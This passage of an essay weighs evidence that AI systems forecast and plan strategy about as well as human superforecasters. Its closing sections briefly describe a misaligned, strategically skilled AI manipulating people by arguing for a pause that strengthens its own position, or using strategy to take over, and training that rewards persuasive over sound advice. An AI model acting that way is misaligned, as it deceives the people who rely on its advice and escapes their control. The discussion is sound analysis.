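The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. A small real difference in either direction could easily go undetected in data like these.

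The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in July 2024, so people and AI systems answered different questions. It adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. The AI record is also very short. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026, so its oldest forecasts were about ten weeks old when the institute announced the result.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally forecast and update better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to defend them, but the experiments described above show that teamwork improves accuracy. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

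Even parity came sooner than most people expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, and the median expert thought it would by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One respondent said that developers were entering so many systems that one of them would eventually pass by chance.

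Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to AI systems ("bots") and to ten professional forecasters with strong records. It combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability they gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. For example, if the professionals gave the outcome 70% and the bots gave it 57%, the bots score about −20.

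| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between the professional and bot teams is far too small to show which was better. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

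According to Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), the spring comparison used 99 questions, which resolved within about four months. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, so Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone doesn't apply.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, point the same way. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reverses his view from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard he cites is public. In August 2026 a bot was in the lead, and bots held five of the top ten places. The cup has only about 50 questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins.

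### Do they improve on the market price?

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. If a bet that pays a dollar costs 36 cents, that price implies the event has about a 36% chance of happening. A forecaster could get a respectable score by copying that figure.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how respectable a forecaster's score is on the tournament leaderboard, which subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. If the market gave an event 70%, a forecaster gave it 80%, and it happened, the forecaster scores 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

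Of the 527 entries with enough answers to test, 442 did clearly worse than the price available to them. None did clearly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests at once. Many entries are simple or outdated models, so the total is weak evidence about the best ones. Cassi's system came closest to doing clearly better, with an average of −0.022, followed by the superforecasters with −0.017.

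Either result would look significant if it were treated as a single test. Dominus thinks this treatment is fair because other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi's system before this analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but Cassi's system attracted attention by topping the leaderboard, which was based partly on the same data.

The benchmark's own test models depended heavily on the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering "50%" scores 50. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. These are basic models without search tools, so the gap between having the price and not having it may be smaller for a system like Cassi's.

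In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research found that general-purpose models added almost no information to the market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added about ten times as much, though only one round of human forecasts was available for comparison. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions and found that it only matched the market. Good Judgment points out that the system's explanations cited market prices as a main source.

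Some developers say their systems make money, which the systems couldn't do by copying market prices. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) mentions a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell theirs. Traders can also choose where to bet, so a system can profit by beating the price on a few neglected questions.

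Most strategic questions, such as whether a particular alliance would prevent a war over the next fifteen years, have no market price to start from. The Metaculus results are more encouraging here because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, although the bots can still look up prices elsewhere.

### Choosing ventures and running a company

Two studies come closer to strategy. Csaszar and colleagues tested whether AI models could pick successful ventures from 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the forecasts were made within three days in autumn 2025, before anyone knew the results, which arrived within weeks.

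Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and chose the one it expected to raise more. It judged every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, about three each. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
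|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

(The paper also gives the best investor's share of correct pairs as about 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better.)

The last column shows the total raised by each forecaster's top five choices as a share of the total raised by the five most successful projects. On this measure, the managers did about as well as the best models. One project raised $482,000, about two-fifths of the top five's total, so a forecaster's score depended heavily on picking it. Someone who needs to find one enormous success might reasonably prefer the managers to the investor who ranked the other projects better.

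The models' lead over the managers is hard to attribute to chance, but their lead over the best investor is less certain. With only 30 projects, a lead as large as the one over the best investor could appear by luck about 6% of the time. Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, while the investor was the best of only three. And each model's ranking averaged 870 judgments, whereas each investor ranked the projects once. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human participants, the models did slightly worse.

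In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on a longer series of decisions. In their simulation, which is widely used in business schools, the player runs a battery company for eight years. At first, an established battery brings in 80% of revenue and a newer technology brings in the rest. Every year the player sets prices, predicts sales and divides a small research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery. The newer technology can replace it, but only after several years of steady investment.

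Four of six models could already explain how to win the original simulation, so Allen and McDonald disguised every name in it. They scored each run on three equally weighted measures: total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year.

OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, had the highest average score. It and several other models from that period beat the average of 249 MBA students. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out months later and did better on most other tests, scored below the students. They earned high profits from the old battery and neglected the new one. In one run, GPT-5 planned to pause all research on the new technology.

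The same pattern appeared when Allen and McDonald turned off the simulation's rule that dismisses players who miss their sales forecasts, so that rule does not explain why the newer models did badly. Telling the models to concentrate on the new technology helped GPT-5 slightly but harmed o3-mini, which overspent and was dismissed much earlier.

But nobody had told the models or the students whether profit or growth mattered more. Two of the three measures reward revenue, so an owner who cared mainly about profit would rank GPT-5 much higher. The students were also taking a course on innovation, which probably led them to expect the new technology to matter. The results show that newer models aren't necessarily better strategists by a given standard, but part of the gap comes from a disagreement about goals.

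The Kickstarter forecasts covered a few weeks, and no rival reacted to them. The simulation covers eight years, but a program generates the events. Neither study shows how well AI systems would judge real events five years ahead.

Strategists also need to know what each available action would lead to. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

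### What could developers reward?

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to make better judgments. The model answers a question several times, reasoning differently each time. A program then scores the answers and adjusts the model to make the kind of reasoning behind the best ones more likely. After many thousands of questions, this can change the model's behaviour a great deal, so the result depends on what earns a high score. There are four obvious candidates:

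| Training signal | What earns a reward | Examples available | Wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forecasting questions | Accuracy, such as a low Brier score | Thousands a year, or more if programs write them | As long as the horizon |
| Past events | Accuracy | Very many, but only from after the model's knowledge ends | None |
| Simulations | Whatever the designers count as success | Practically unlimited | None |
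| Ratings of strategic advice | Experts' approval | As many as experts have time to read | Hours |

**New forecasting questions** provide the most trustworthy reward, but a noisy one. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and a model answers 70% on one attempt and 60% on another. The worse answer scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Telling the two apart by the standard used earlier for strategists would take about 520 independent questions like this. In the two years to August 2026, ForecastBench accumulated about 3,200 resolved market questions.

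The main obstacle is the longer wait for outcomes. A ten-year question written today can't be scored until 2036, so developers train on short-range questions and hope that the skill carries over, which it may not. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved "no", and Metaculus's standard instructions for bots include giving extra weight to the status quo. That is good advice over three months, but many more of the borders in Tetlock's study changed within 25 years than within five. A model that had learned to expect little change could therefore do badly over longer periods.

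Using **past events** avoids the wait for outcomes. For example, a developer can take a model whose training data ends in 2024 and ask it about 2025. The danger is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model. Telling the model to ignore that information isn't enough. In one experiment, a 52% gap in Brier scores remained between models given this instruction and models that didn't have the information.

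Search engines also leak, because a page dated before an event may include later updates. The developers of a system called AIA Forecaster found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. At that rate, a system that read 50 results for each question would encounter at least one leak on 56% of questions if leaks were spread evenly. Leaks probably cluster around certain questions, so the true share would be lower.

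Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Few people in early 2019 would have thought to ask whether a new coronavirus would close schools within a year, so the question suggests that something happened. Developers can reduce this problem by using only questions that people wrote at the time.

To practise ten-year forecasts this way, a model would have to know nothing about the decade it is forecasting. A developer could train a model only on text written before 2010 and ask it about 2020. But that model would have much less text to learn from than current models do, and many of the questions would depend on the same few surprises, such as the pandemic.

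**Simulations** offer as much practice as a developer can pay for, but a model will learn the simulator's rules whether or not they match reality. In the battery simulation, steady investment in the new technology tends to pay off. Suppose such an investment costs $10 million and returns $40 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A model trained in a simulation where these investments always succeed would learn to predict a $30 million profit. If only one in five succeeds in reality, the average result is a $2 million loss.

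Varying the rules would help, as it would in a test of people. Csaszar and colleagues suggest building "market engines", like the physics simulators in which robots practise before they enter the real world. But it is much harder to check a simulated rival government against the real one than to check a physics simulator against a falling object.

**Expert ratings** can cover questions that no simulator or tournament can, including what goals to pursue. But experts give higher ratings to advice that sounds good. In a 2023 trial that Allen and McDonald describe, consultants worked on a difficult business case with or without help from GPT-4. Those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, yet their written recommendations received higher ratings for quality.

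Training would make this worse because it rewards whatever raters like. Suppose a rating is the sum of the advice's soundness and its persuasiveness, which vary independently and equally. Advice that scores four points above average will then, on average, be only two points sounder and two points more persuasive. Raters may also be poor judges, like the investor whose ranking of Kickstarter projects was barely better than chance.

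### What happened when developers trained on outcomes?

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that training on outcomes improves short-range forecasts. Lightning Rod, an AI company, trained a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on past events. Its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.179 on Metaculus questions not seen in training, compared with 0.211 for a model about seven times as large without this training.

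Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in a similar way. The model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But these were past questions, so information about the outcomes may have leaked to the model. Other researchers have also brought small open models close to the previous generation of commercial ones, though by May 2026 none had matched the best models of the time.

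Rewarding agreement with a crowd worked less well. Metaculus adjusted the instructions for one model, GPT-4.1, which brought its forecasts closer to those of the site's users. But the model scored lower on about 350 new questions, averaging 2.76 points with the new instructions and 4.71 with the old ones. This is a single comparison, and changing instructions is a much weaker method than training, but it illustrates how a measure that helps to identify good human forecasters can become less useful once someone optimises for it.

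None of these experiments appears to have tested forecasts five years or more ahead. The experiments show that developers can improve a model's judgment when outcomes are known quickly, which was also when people's skill was easiest to detect.

### How is testing a model different from testing a person?

A developer can freeze a model and ask it thousands of questions, so its skill doesn't change during testing. The developer can also change one fact in a case, such as whether a treaty exists, and see how the model's advice changes. The model can answer the second version with no memory of the first, which a human strategist can't do.

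But a thousand answers may provide much less evidence than they seem to, because the same assumptions shape all of a model's answers. Suppose luck on each question varies 16 times as much as skill, as in the Good Judgment Project, and errors on any two questions correlate at only 0.05. A thousand questions would then provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and the model's record would have a reliability of about 0.55, no better than that of the strategist who has seen 20 results by the age of 60. Comparing two models on the same questions helps, since a surprise that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the gap between them.

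Different models also tend to make similar mistakes. In the Kickstarter study, the rankings from all versions of GPT-5 except the smallest correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97. Combining all the models gave a worse ranking than Gemini's alone. Wilson reports a similar result from Metaculus in summer 2026, when a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the ten best scored −0.26.

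Shared mistakes would matter more if many organisations relied on the same model. When a thousand companies each hire their own strategist, some will be too optimistic and others too cautious. If they all consult one model, they may all make the same bad investment in the same year.

Another difference is that developers replace models long before anyone could know their ten-year results. A company can keep an old model and score its forecasts in 2036, but by then it will want to know about a different model. The old model's record would be useful only if its skill carried over to the newer one. In the battery simulation, GPT-5 did worse than o3-mini, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, and this suggests that the skill may not carry over.

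Developers could test a training method instead of a particular model by applying it to text written before 1990, 2000 and 2010, then scoring each resulting model on the decade that followed. This would avoid the wait for outcomes, but three decades contain few independent surprises. Anyone who tried enough methods would eventually find one that scored well on all three by chance.

### Would better strategists make AI safer?

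Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks someone should deliberately try to make AI systems better strategists. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he argues that a system with good enough strategic judgment might recognise the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. It might see that this was too dangerous because neither it nor anyone else yet knew how to keep its successors aligned, meaning reliably directed at what people want. It could then help people agree on a pause.

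Dai previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy so they could help with the hardest questions about alignment. He now thinks strategy may be easier to teach. Both fields offer little feedback from reality and depend on human evaluations, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is. Developers can also start with smaller strategic problems, which are easier to train on.

Dai wants AI systems to persuade and advise people, who would still make the decision. He distinguishes this from having the systems refuse to do research that would make AI more capable. A company would probably treat refusal as a fault and train it away.

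One critic argues that strategic ability will improve anyway as models become more capable, so a special effort would add little. The critic would rather work on ways to check AI advice, so that rival governments and companies could all trust it. Forecasting seems to have improved along with general ability. The battery simulation is a counterexample, but it is only one task and its scoring partly reflects a choice of goals.

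Others doubt that a lack of insight is the problem. Plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, and they haven't been able to stop the work. An AI system that agreed with them would help only if it could also get competing countries to cooperate. Companies might also train their systems to play down the risks, either deliberately or by rewarding answers that suit their plans.

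Dai himself raises the most serious objection, which is that better strategy would help a misaligned system take over. He therefore recommends the approach only to people who are fairly confident that roughly human-level AI systems will be aligned but who worry about what comes next. If better strategic judgment would do nine times as much harm in a misaligned system as it would do good in an aligned one, improving it would be worthwhile only if the system were more than 90% likely to be aligned.

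Dai's plan would also require people to recognise good long-range advice. A misaligned but strategically skilled system might argue for a pause that strengthened its own position, or against one that people needed. If experts rate persuasive mistakes highly, a convincing argument from such a system would be weak evidence that its advice was right.

### Can people trust AI forecasts of unusual events?

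In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander tried two AI systems on a long-horizon question, whether Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. FutureSearch's system read more than 200 sources in five minutes, charged $8 and answered 7%. Preseen's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their close agreement doesn't show they are right, because all three may rely on the same evidence and habits of reasoning.

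Alexander thinks it would be foolish to doubt superforecasters on the kinds of questions they have a record on, such as who will win the next election. He is less sure about questions that are long-term, affect a whole society or are "truly weird". He doesn't know whether AI forecasters would do better on those than the thoughtful people someone already trusts.

Alexander also asked both systems how likely it was that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. People in his own movement had just committed a lot of money and effort to getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

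Some evidence supports him. AI specialists have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have, and AI forecasters seem to share the superforecasters' weakness in this area. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of this happening by the end of the year.

But a treaty is mainly a political question. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have done much worse on politics, international relations and culture. In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, for instance, the technical forecasts mostly held up but the political ones mostly didn't. If Nardo is right, the specialists' record on AI progress is a poor reason to prefer their view of the treaty to the AI systems' estimates.

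The two estimates also omit how much a campaign would raise the chance of the treaty, which is what a donor most needs to know. They give only the overall chance that the treaty will happen, including the effect of whatever its supporters are likely to do. Raising that chance from 1% to 2% might be well worth the money if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. To estimate the increase, an AI system would have to compare the future with and without the campaign, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions of this kind.
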